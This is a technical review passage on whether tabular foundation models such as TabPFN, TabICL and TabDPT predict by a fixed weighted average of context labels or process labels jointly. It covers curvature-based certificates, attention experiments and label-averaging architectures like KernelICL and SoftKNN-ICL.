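Before the network receives the labels, the software standardises them by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Prices of 10, 12 and 30 for A, B and C become −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41. Unless the labels are all equal, $n$ standardised labels $\tilde y_i$ sum to zero and their squares sum to $n$, so they lie on a sphere. Because their sum is fixed, one standardised label can't change unless at least one other does. If C's price rises from 30 to 40, its standardised value is still 1.41, while A's goes from −0.82 to −0.78 and B's from −0.59 to −0.63.

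Derivatives, however, also describe what the network would do with labels off the sphere. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the problem by adding a term to a fixed-weight map:

$$g(\tilde y) = b + \sum_i a_i \tilde y_i + q\Bigl(\sum_i \tilde y_i^2 - n\Bigr).$$

The bracket is zero for every set of standardised labels, so the extra term never changes a prediction. But the sensitivity to label $i$ is now $a_i + 2q\tilde y_i$, and its derivative with respect to that label is $2q$, which can be any size. With $q = 5$, a label's apparent weight rises by 10 for each unit increase in the label, even though every prediction uses fixed weights. A trained network could easily contain such terms, because training never evaluates it off the sphere and so does nothing to remove them.

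### Two certificates

The obvious fix is to consider only small label changes that stay on the sphere. These changes keep the sum of the labels at zero and are perpendicular to the current label vector, which leaves $n-2$ independent directions. The matrix $P = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top/n - \tilde y\tilde y^\top/n$ projects a label change onto these directions, and $PHP$ contains the second derivatives, or curvature, along them.

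This repair isn't enough, because the sphere is curved and a straight step leaves it slightly. A perpendicular step of length $\delta$ raises the sum of squares by $\delta^2$, so the extra term in the example becomes $q\delta^2$, and second derivatives pick up exactly the terms in $\delta^2$. Fortunately, the false curvature is $2q$ in every direction. Nguyen and colleagues prove that any smooth map that agrees with a fixed-weight map on the sphere can have only this uniform kind of curvature. Subtracting the average curvature therefore removes it:

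$$T = PHP - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(PHP)}{n-2}\,P, \qquad A_T = \lVert T\rVert_F .$$

Here $\lVert T\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $T$. If $A_T$ is not zero, the model does not use fixed weights.

A model that caps each price separately would also have a nonzero $A_T$, so another certificate is needed for joint processing. Separate transformations contribute only diagonal entries to $H$. We can't simply look for off-diagonal entries, though, because the projection $P$ mixes the labels. Instead, Nguyen and colleagues find the diagonal matrix $D$ that best explains $T$ and measure what is left:

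$$X_{\text{sep}} = \min_{D\ \text{diagonal}} \bigl\lVert T - T_D \bigr\rVert_F ,$$

where $T_D$ is the result of putting $D$ through the same two corrections as $H$. A nonzero $X_{\text{sep}}$ excludes both fixed weights and separate transformations, and so establishes joint label processing. A value of zero proves nothing, because some other kind of map might also give zero.

The certificates need enough examples. With three houses, only one direction is left on the sphere, so subtracting its average curvature always gives zero. $X_{\text{sep}}$ can reliably detect interaction only with five or more examples.

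Nguyen and colleagues checked the method on three maps they built, each with 256 labels. The uncorrected measure in the table is the average relative change in the sensitivities after shuffling the labels.

| Constructed map | Uncorrected change in sensitivities | $A_T$ | $X_{\text{sep}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights on the sphere | 1.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate transformation of each label | 1.23 | 1.11 | 0 |
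| Interacting labels | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The values predicted to be zero are zero to within rounding error. The uncorrected measure is higher for the fixed-weight map than for the map whose labels interact, so using it would have led to the wrong conclusion.

### Results for five models

The experiment covered TabICLv2, TabPFN-3, TabPFN-2.6, Google's TabFM, and TabDPT, which was pretrained on real rather than synthetic tables. Nguyen and colleagues computed the second derivatives on four regression datasets, one synthetic and three real, using three contexts of 256 rows and four test examples per context. They report $A_T^2$ as a share of the squared curvature on the sphere, and $X_{\text{sep}}^2$ as a share of $A_T^2$.

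| Model | Share left after removing uniform curvature | Share of that due to interaction, mean | Lowest and highest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 98.7% | 63.1% | 32%, 86% |
| TabPFN-3 | 98.5% | 70.8% | 50%, 89% |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 97.7% | 73.4% | 57%, 84% |
| TabFM | 99.2% | 67.5% | 25%, 92% |
| TabDPT | 98.3% | 40.4% | 24%, 50% |

Neither fixed weights nor separate transformations can explain the results of any of the five models on any of the four datasets. The standardisation trap mattered little in practice, since the uniform curvature was only about 1.5% of the total, but the correction was still necessary because nobody could have known that in advance.

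The interaction share measures interaction relative to the curvature, so a share of 63% doesn't mean that interaction accounts for 63% of the prediction, or even that interaction is large. On the pol dataset, all five models had their lowest interaction share but their largest $X_{\text{sep}}$ relative to the size of their sensitivities. The share was low because the part of the curvature that separate transformations can explain rose even more than the interaction did.

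Nguyen and colleagues built 12 copies of each model with random parameters and found that $A_T$ was nonzero in these too, so some nonlinearity comes from the architecture. On the two datasets in this comparison, the share of interaction was at least 29% for every test example in the trained models and at most 3.4% in the random copies. Part of the difference could have come from trained attention being more concentrated, so they also matched that concentration in random copies of two architectures. This raised the share to 16% in TabICLv2 and 0.4% in TabPFN-2.6, still far below the trained models, so training evidently produces most of the interaction.

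### Labels that act through the query-key scores

Labels could interact in many parts of a network, and the query-key scores are only one of them. In a single attention step that averages labels, $\hat y = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i$, the sensitivity to label $j$ has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial y_j} = \alpha_j + \sum_i \frac{\partial \alpha_i}{\partial y_j}\, y_i .$$

The attention weight $\alpha_j$ is the label's direct effect as a value. The sum is its indirect effect, which arises when the label changes the scores and redistributes the weights.

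A stop-gradient removes the indirect effect from the derivatives by treating the query-key scores as constants during differentiation. The network still computes its scores and prediction as usual. When Nguyen and colleagues applied this at every attention step, $X_{\text{sep}}$ fell by 85% on average, with drops ranging from 75% in TabDPT to 95% in TabPFN-2.6. Most of the measured interaction therefore passes through the query-key scores. This holds even in TabDPT, which adds labels only to the value vectors in each layer, so labels can reach the queries and keys only through the output of earlier layers.

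The stop-gradient leaves every prediction unchanged, so it can't show whether the models need label-dependent scores to predict well. Nguyen and colleagues also note that an equivalent network that arranges its computations differently could divide the curvature differently between the blocked paths and the others.

They came closer to a causal test by computing the scores with all labels set to zero, then substituting those scores into a run with the real labels. The squared error rose in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset and fell in the other three, and the median error was about five times the original. But a vector of zeros isn't on the sphere, so these scores came from an input that the network never receives in normal use. The later layers also combined the scores with internal vectors that didn't match them.

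Small transformers trained from scratch suggest that a network can handle outliers without query-key scores that depend on the labels. The task was to predict smooth functions from noisy labels, 15% of which were outliers. A network whose scores could depend on the labels had a mean squared error of 0.0198. A network that computed its scores from the features alone and processed the labels in a separate nonlinear stream had an error of 0.0215. The separate stream made this network considerably larger, but a slimmer version still had an error within 20% of that of the network with label-dependent scores. A network restricted to fixed weights had an error of 0.0388, so handling outliers did require some nonlinear treatment of the labels.

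### Why an accurate vote is still possible

Joint label processing is consistent with the finding that an attention-weighted vote reproduces most of TabPFNv2's classifications, because the vote uses the weights from the same forward pass as the prediction. Suppose a model predicts 12.3 for the test house with the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. We then change A's price from 10 to 20, and the weights shift to 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. The new prediction is 0.40 × 20 + 0.50 × 12 + 0.10 × 30 = 17. Both predictions are weighted averages of the labels, so a vote that uses the weights from each pass reproduces them exactly. If the weights had stayed fixed, the second prediction would have been 19.

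The attention weight on A was 0.67, but raising A's price by 10 raised the prediction by 4.7 rather than 6.7. An attention weight can therefore describe how a model combined the labels without predicting the effect of changing one.

The last step of TabPFN-3's classifier averages the context examples' labels by design. According to *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), the keys in that step are the examples' internal vectors. Earlier layers have already mixed label information into those vectors. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about KernelICL, the model from *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, whose final kernel compares vectors computed from both features and labels.

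These experiments covered only regression and did not include TabPFNv2 or Mitra, the two models for which a vote works best. A direct test for those models would be to record the attention weights for one table, change some labels, and check whether the old weights predict the new output.

### How far the models are from fixed weights

A model can fail an exact test and still be close to a fixed-weight map for the labels it receives in practice. To measure this, Nguyen and colleagues kept a table's features constant, drew 300 new sets of labels from roughly the same task, and fitted a single set of weights to the model's predictions. On held-out label sets, these weights explained a median of 72% of the variance in the predictions. The same procedure recovered a genuine kernel regression exactly.

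The figure was between 93% and 99% on the synthetic dataset and between 57% and 75% on the real ones. Shuffling the labels across rows instead, which destroys the relation between features and labels, lowered the median to 48%. This pattern would fit a model that uses the labels to identify the kind of task and then applies nearly constant weights while the task stays the same. But the figures on synthetic data could be high simply because the noise in that dataset is small. Redrawing it barely changes the labels, and any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance.

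Nguyen and colleagues leave three explanations open. The model might infer the task, it might reweight the test example's neighbours according to their labels, or the labels might shape the examples' internal vectors. The researchers tested a simple form of reweighting, in which each row's weight combines a Gaussian kernel of its distance with an exponential function of how far its label is from the mean. This explained a median of 2% of the variance in three models' predictions, so if the models do reweight neighbours, they do it in some other way.

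The certificates also don't use the test example's true target, so they can't show whether label-dependent scores track target similarity better than scores computed from features alone. For example, if a model uses the labels mainly to give outliers less weight, the ranking of most houses might not change.

### Rules and exemplars

Changing the test example can reveal things that changing the labels can't. A design called partial exposure, from *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021), leaves out one combination of two features and then tests the learner on it. Suppose houses near the station sell quickly, with or without a garden, and a house that is far from the station and has no garden sells slowly. The test house is far from the station and has a garden.

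| Distance | Garden | Sale |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Yes | Quick |
| Near | No | Quick |
| Far | No | Slow |
| Far | Yes | ? |

A learner that looks for the simplest rule predicts a slow sale from distance alone. A learner that compares the test house with each example on all features finds one shared feature with the first house and one with the third, so it has equal support for quick and slow.

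A weighted average of the labels can give the rule's answer if its similarity scores ignore gardens, so a model that follows the rule may still be using retrieval. But its answers limit which weights it could be using. If quick is coded as +1 and slow as −1, and the weights are positive and sum to one, the third house needs more than half the weight to predict a slow sale. In a second town with the same houses, gardens decide and only the first house sold quickly. The right answer there is a quick sale, so the first house needs more than half the weight. Weights that depend only on the houses' features are the same in both towns, so if they are positive, they can't give both answers. Least squares gets both right with weights of 1, −1 and 1. A model that gets both towns right must therefore use signed weights, let the labels change its weights, or do something other than weighting labels.

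Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, applied the design to small transformers with two-part vectors as inputs. The networks split their answers evenly between the two labels when the examples were in the context, as expected from a comparison on all features, but followed the rule completely when they had learned the examples in training.

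Chan and colleagues gave a language model with 70 billion parameters colour and shape words with nonsense labels, and compared its answers with a control in which neither feature was more predictive. The model followed the predictive feature more often than in the control, so it was partly rule-based in context. A model with 7 billion parameters was less rule-based, and one with 1 billion was hardly rule-based at all. Increasing size alone didn't make small transformers rule-based, but pretraining them on sequences that required rule-based answers did. Whether a network compares examples on all their features depends partly on its pretraining data, so results for language models may not carry over to tabular models pretrained on synthetic tables.

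*Do Tabular Foundation Models Learn Rules or Memorize Exemplars?* (ICML 2026) adapts controlled experiments of this kind to six tabular foundation models. It uses settings that separate interpolation between context examples from extrapolation by a rule, and tracks the models' behavior across layers and as the number of examples grows. Models with similar accuracy often generalised in quite different ways. Commonly, early layers behaved as if they compared examples, while deeper layers behaved more as if they applied a rule.

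That trend fits poorly with a model that extracts a rule early and then looks up similar rows. It fits better with layers that gradually identify which features matter, so that a late comparison ignores the rest. Any such result also depends on how the investigator turns the intermediate layers' vectors into predictions, since those layers make none of their own.

Shaheen and colleagues emphasize retrieval more. Across 88 models, each pretrained on a single table, they found a correlation of 0.89 between how well a model retrieves from its context and how well it predicts on new data. They conclude that tabular in-context learning consists largely of retrieving and aggregating by similarity. The correlation is strong, but a model that uses its context poorly will do badly on both measures, whatever method the better models use.

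Predicting targets beyond the range of the labels is a harder test, because no average with positive weights can exceed the largest label. *TabularMath* (2026) uses tables whose targets follow from a calculation, and asks for answers that are exact to the nearest integer, including for rows whose answers are larger than any in the training data. TabPFN-2.5, the strongest tabular method in the comparison, fits the numerical relationship well. But *TabularMath* finds that tabular foundation models fail to reproduce the calculation, and attributes this to their inductive bias (the kinds of pattern a model favors) rather than missing information. Success beyond the label range would rule out pure label averaging. Failure is only weak evidence for it, because a model can also miss exact answers if its pretraining tables were too smooth, or if it predicts probabilities for ranges of values instead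 of computing a number.

### Random and flipped labels in language models

The best-known experiments that change labels are older ones on language models. If a model only averages the labels in its prompt, its accuracy should fall to chance when those labels are random. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues found that random labels barely reduced accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. They argued that the examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

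Later work qualified this. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues flipped the labels, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa. Large models often followed the flipped labels, while small ones tended to stick to the words' usual meanings. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2024), Kossen, Gal and Rainforth looked at predicted probabilities as well as accuracy and found that the labels in the prompt almost always matter. Accuracy alone can hide the effect, because a model whose confidence in the right answer drops from 95% to 60% is still right. They also found that models struggle to fully overcome preferences from pretraining.

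These experiments separate what a model takes from its prompt from what it already knew. They don't distinguish fixed weights from joint processing, because either kind of model can follow flipped labels. For that, an investigator could use four versions of a prompt, one with the original labels, one with label $i$ flipped, one with label $j$ flipped and one with both flipped. If $f$ is the predicted probability of "positive", label averaging with fixed weights implies

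$$f_{\text{both}} - f_i - f_j + f_{\text{original}} = 0 .$$

Standardisation poses no problem here, because a prompt contains the labels as words.

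## Models built to predict by an explicit weighted average of labels

If good prediction needs more than a weighted average of labels, a model that can do nothing else should be less accurate. Several groups have tested this by building the average into the model. The last step assigns each context example a weight and outputs the weighted average of the labels, so the averaging and dependence claims hold by design. The remaining question is how much this restriction reduces accuracy.

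Two-class classification is an easy version of the test. With labels of 0 and 1, a weighted average can express any probability, so the restriction only limits how the model arrives at one. With numerical targets, the restriction also keeps predictions within the range of the labels.

### A kernel in place of TabICL's output network

KernelICL, the model from *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, starts from TabICL. TabICL turns each test example into a vector of 512 numbers, and a small feed-forward network converts that vector into class probabilities. KernelICL drops this network. A learned matrix projects the vectors of the test example and the context examples to $h_*$ and $h_i$, and the prediction is

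$$\hat y = \sum_i \frac{K(h_*, h_i)}{\sum_j K(h_*, h_j)}\, y_i .$$

The researchers tried three kernels.

| Kernel | $K(h_*, h_i)$ |
|---|---|
| Dot product | $\exp(\gamma\, h_* \cdot h_i)$ |
| Gaussian | $\exp(-\gamma \lVert h_* - h_i \rVert^2)$ |
| Nearest neighbours | 1 for the $k$ examples closest to $h_*$, 0 for the rest |

Cross-validation on the context examples sets $\gamma$ or $k$ separately for each table. The neighbourhood can therefore be narrower for larger tables, unlike one whose width is fixed in pretraining.

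A distance between $h_*$ and $h_i$ makes sense only if both come from the same function. TabICL's last stage treats labelled and unlabelled rows differently, so two identical houses get different vectors if only one has a label. KernelICL passes the context examples through that stage a second time as unlabelled rows and uses the resulting vectors, so identical houses have a distance of zero. On large tables, the second pass nearly doubles the time to compute the vectors.

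The researchers fine-tuned TabICL with the kernel in place on 320,000 synthetic tables. The nearest-neighbour version reuses the vectors from the Gaussian version, because gradient descent can't train through a hard choice of neighbours. As a control, they fine-tuned TabICL the same way but kept a feed-forward output network.

They also measured how many context examples each prediction effectively uses, with the perplexity of the weights:

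$$\mathrm{PPL}(w) = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i w_i \log w_i\Bigr).$$

Equal weights on five examples give a perplexity of 5. Weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 on the three sold houses give a perplexity of about 2.3, so the prediction uses the equivalent of 2.3 equally weighted houses. Dividing the perplexity by the number of context examples gives the share of the context that the prediction uses. The results are averages over 55 two-class datasets.

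| Model | Accuracy | Share of context in use |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, averaged over 32 variants of the input | 83.33% | |
| TabICL, single pass | 83.05% | |
| Fine-tuned control with a feed-forward output | 82.91% | |
| KernelICL, dot product | 82.88% | 28.8% |
| KernelICL, Gaussian | 82.87% | 28.6% |
| KernelICL, nearest neighbours, tuned $k$ | 82.79% | 11.9% |
| KernelICL, nearest neighbours, $k = 5$ | 81.28% | 0.3% |

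When cross-validation sets the width, the label average is 0.03 to 0.12 percentage points less accurate than the control. The paper also reports no statistically significant difference from TabICL or TabPFN, but this is weak evidence of similar accuracy, because by the same criterion the Gaussian version doesn't differ from CatBoost, a decision-tree method whose average accuracy is 1.4 points lower.

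The most accurate versions average over many context examples rather than a few comparable ones. In a table with 1,000 context examples, a share of 28.6% is 286 examples. Using only five neighbours lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. The weights may be broad because the fine-tuned vectors form a cluster for each class. Averaging over the nearest cluster would then work much like a prototype readout.

A version closer to ordinary attention uses the dot-product kernel with separate projections for test and context examples, and skips the second pass. It reaches 82.79% accuracy, but its weights spread over 47% of the context. Using a single function for both kinds of example therefore seems to concentrate the weights without hurting accuracy.

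### Visible weights from an opaque similarity

Almost any classifier can produce its predictions as a weighted average of labels. For example, a black box might give every house a probability of selling quickly. We can then predict for a test house by giving equal weight to all the sold houses with about the same black-box probability, and no weight to the others. If the black box gives the test house 0.9 and is well calibrated, about nine in ten of those houses sold quickly, so the average is about 0.9. Anyone can inspect these weights, but they come entirely from the black box's probabilities.

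KernelICL is open to the same objection. Its vectors come from the stage of TabICL whose output a small network originally converted into a prediction. Two houses may have close vectors because the model predicts the same outcome for both, which is prediction similarity, even if the houses share few features.

The vectors also depend on the labels. TabICL adds each context example's label to its vector before the last stage, where every row can attend to the labelled vectors. If a context example is run through the model again without its label, its labelled copy is still in the context, so the example can get its own label from the copy. A test example can't do this. Removing the copy would prevent the problem but would require a separate pass for each context example. Changing one label can also change the other examples' vectors, and therefore their weights, so the labels are processed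 jointly.

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) make a narrower claim in *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning*, a later version of the KernelICL paper. They replace "interpretable" in the title with "inspectable", a term they apply only to the prediction layer. In their example, the model classified a 67-year-old without diabetes as diabetic. The three neighbours they list all have diabetes, and their glucose readings are within four units of the patient's. A doctor could see that two of the three are much younger than the patient and overrule the model. But the doctor couldn't tell from the list why the model gave glucose priority over age.

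With two classes, a model that predicts by a weighted average of labels is wrong exactly when the wrong class receives most of the weight. KernelICL's accuracy of about 83% is therefore also the share of test examples for which the right class receives most of the weight. For the other 17%, most of the weight goes to the class the model predicts and not to the target class.

### Learning the similarity from scratch

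KernelICL inherits most of what it knows from TabICL, so its accuracy might depend on earlier training without the restriction. Koshil, Feurer and Eggensperger (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Soft Nearest Neighbor Classifiers for Intelligible Tabular Machine Learning*, trained a label-averaging model from the start. Their SoftKNN-ICL passes the table through a 12-layer transformer, which produces a vector $e_*$ for the test example and $e_i$ for each context example. The weights are

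$$\alpha_i = \operatorname{softmax}_i\bigl(e_*^\top W e_i\bigr),$$

where $W$ is a single learned matrix that does the work of the query and key projections together. The context labels are part of the transformer's input, so they can affect the weights here too.

After training on 24.6 million synthetic tables, SoftKNN-ICL had an average AUC of 0.880 on 30 datasets. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member. TabForestPFN, an unrestricted model trained on the same kind of synthetic data, scored 0.882, and the original TabPFN scored 0.886, so the restriction again lowered AUC very little.

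Koshil and colleagues then kept only the highest-weighted examples for each prediction. AUC fell to 0.861 with ten examples, 0.846 with five and 0.775 with one. The five nearest neighbours in the raw features gave 0.827, so the learned weights find more useful examples. Part of the decline is due to how AUC works, because a single example can only give a score of 0 or 1, which leaves many test examples tied.

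Plots of a few two-dimensional toy problems suggest why the learned weights do better. SoftKNN-ICL spread its weight over more examples where nearby labels disagreed, and relied on a few where the nearest labels agreed. A kernel computed from the features alone couldn't adjust this way, because the noise is visible only in the labels. The plots don't show how the network selects examples, and Koshil and colleagues acknowledge that this remains unclear.

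### A second look at the labels

*RowNet* makes the influence of labels on the weights explicit. It isn't an in-context learner in the strict sense, because it trains on the table it predicts for, but it scores examples in a form that is easy to read. For each sold property it builds a list $m_i$ of similarities to the test property. A categorical column contributes 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A numerical column with a difference of $\Delta$ contributes three values, such as $1/(1+\Delta)$, that shrink as the difference grows. The first step's weights and provisional prediction are

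$$\alpha_i = \operatorname{softmax}_i(w \cdot m_i), \qquad \hat y^{(1)} = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i .$$

The second step adds two measures $\psi_i$ of how close each label is to $\hat y^{(1)}$ and scores the properties again with eight heads. The weights of head $h$ are $\alpha_{ih} = \operatorname{softmax}_i(w_h \cdot [m_i, \psi_i])$, and the final prediction is

$$\hat y = \sum_h \pi_h \Bigl( \sum_i \alpha_{ih}\, y_i + r_h \Bigr),$$

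where $\pi_h$ is the share given to each head and $r_h$ is a correction from a small network. The correction means that RowNet isn't a pure label average, and it lets the model price a property above every sale in the table.

The evidence for this design is thin. The only dataset is 7,128 property listings from Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan. The paper gives two figures for RowNet's average percentage error in the same competition, 7.44% and 8.11%. XGBoost's error was 8.33%, and retrieval without any learning had an error of 14.76%. Learning the similarity clearly helped, but the advantage over XGBoost could be as small as 0.2 percentage points, and the team made 246 submissions to the competition. The paper describes what should happen without the second step or without the correction but reports no measurements of either, so we can't tell whether the second look at the labels improves the predictions.

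### Scores from the inputs alone

Sharma, Singh and Pareek (2025), in *Decoupled-Value Attention for Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, went the other way and kept labels out of the scores entirely. They trained small networks of the family that includes TabPFN, with attention weights

$$\alpha_i = \operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{W_Q\,\varphi(x_*) \cdot W_K\,\varphi(x_i)}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ encodes only the features. The labels enter through the value vectors, and a learned output layer turns the weighted average of those vectors into a prediction.

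The networks learned to predict functions drawn from a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which a kernel sets how strongly the values at any two inputs are correlated. If the kernel and noise level are known, the best prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that depend only on the features, so the task suits input-only scores particularly well. The table gives the mean squared error of the transformer versions, in units of $10^{-4}$.

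| Number of features | Standard attention | Input-only scores | Exact Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.97 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 2.43 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 35.6 | 4.98 | 3.47 |

Input-only scores hardly change the error with one or two features, but cut it by a factor of seven to nine with five or ten. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to labels distorting the similarity in standard attention. Difficulty in training is at least as plausible an explanation, because with ten features the standard networks' loss stopped falling almost immediately. Input-only scores also had much lower error when the smoothness of the functions varied during training, even though the labels then contain information about how wide the neighbourhood should be.

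The best weights for a Gaussian process can be negative, but softmax weights can't. Sharma and colleagues argue that the learned output layer compensates for this, and report that performance collapses when they replace it. The network predicts a probability for each of many ranges of the target, and their replacement copies one number to the output for every range. Every range then gets the same probability whatever the context contains, so performance would have collapsed whether or not the learned layer compensates for the lack of negative weights.

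They also claim to prove that the attention on distant examples vanishes as the context grows. Their bound on the share of attention that distant examples receive is $e^{-\delta}\,|F|/|N|$, where $|F|$ and $|N|$ are the numbers of distant and nearby examples and $\delta$ is a fixed gap between their scores. Both numbers grow with the context and their ratio approaches a constant, so the bound doesn't go to zero. Nagler's result that attention with fixed matrices can't become local therefore still applies to these networks.

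The two regression models in this section, RowNet and the input-only networks, add learned steps after the average. The models that only average labels, KernelICL and SoftKNN-ICL, were tested on classification. These experiments therefore do not show whether averaging labels is enough for numerical targets, where it is most restrictive.

### Discarding the distant examples

Nagler improved the original TabPFN's predictions on large tables by giving it only the nearest neighbours of each test example. Thomas, Ma and colleagues (2024) added further training on each task in *Retrieval & Fine-Tuning for In-Context Tabular Models*. *Localized TabICLv2* (Guta, 2026) applies nearest-neighbour selection to TabICLv2, a much stronger model. It compares the row vectors that TabICLv2 computes before its row-level layers, finds the 32 context examples closest to each test example, and runs the model with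 only those examples as context.

The localised model keeps 97.31% of the full model's accuracy without fine-tuning and 98.64% with it. Choosing neighbours by the learned vectors works better than choosing them by raw features. The fine-tuned version's median speedup is about 2x on batches of test examples and about 249x on single ones.

These percentages are relative to the full model's accuracy, which makes the loss look smaller than it is. If the full model were right 86% of the time, keeping 97.31% of that would mean an accuracy of 83.7%, with about a sixth more errors. If the most common class made up 70% of the data, always predicting it would keep 81% of the full model's accuracy. Still, most of what TabICLv2 needs for a prediction evidently lies in a few dozen nearby examples. Distant examples also contribute, since accuracy rises steadily with the number of neighbours.

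Localising helped TabPFN but made TabICLv2 less accurate, which may be because the two models' attention differs. In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) gave the model a modified softmax that helps it generalise to larger tables, so it may benefit less from a shorter context.

TabICL's column network summarises each column over all the labelled rows. If TabICLv2 does the same, a house that isn't among the 32 neighbours can still affect which houses are chosen. The row vectors can also contain label information.

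When TabICLv2 is given only 32 neighbours, it still runs all its layers on them and could fit a boundary between them or compare class means instead of averaging their labels. *Localized TabICLv2* therefore supports the idea that predictions are local, but doesn't test whether the model averages labels.

### Why a sufficient method need not be the model's own

KernelICL and SoftKNN-ICL show that a weighted average of labels can classify about as well as an unrestricted network, provided that earlier layers compute the similarity. This does not imply that unrestricted networks classify this way, and TabICL is the best counterexample. Biloš and colleagues found that an attention-weighted vote in TabICL was far less accurate than the model itself. Yet fine-tuning TabICL with a kernel at the end produced a label-averaging model within 0.2 points of the single-pass original. If good performance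 with a kernel revealed the original mechanism, the vote should have been accurate before the fine-tuning.

A label average can do well without fine-tuning. In the unmodified TabICLv2, a vote among the examples with the nearest final vectors was nearly as accurate as the model, because those vectors are already grouped by class. Adding a label average at the end therefore tests whether the earlier layers have separated the classes, which they could have done without retrieving similar examples.
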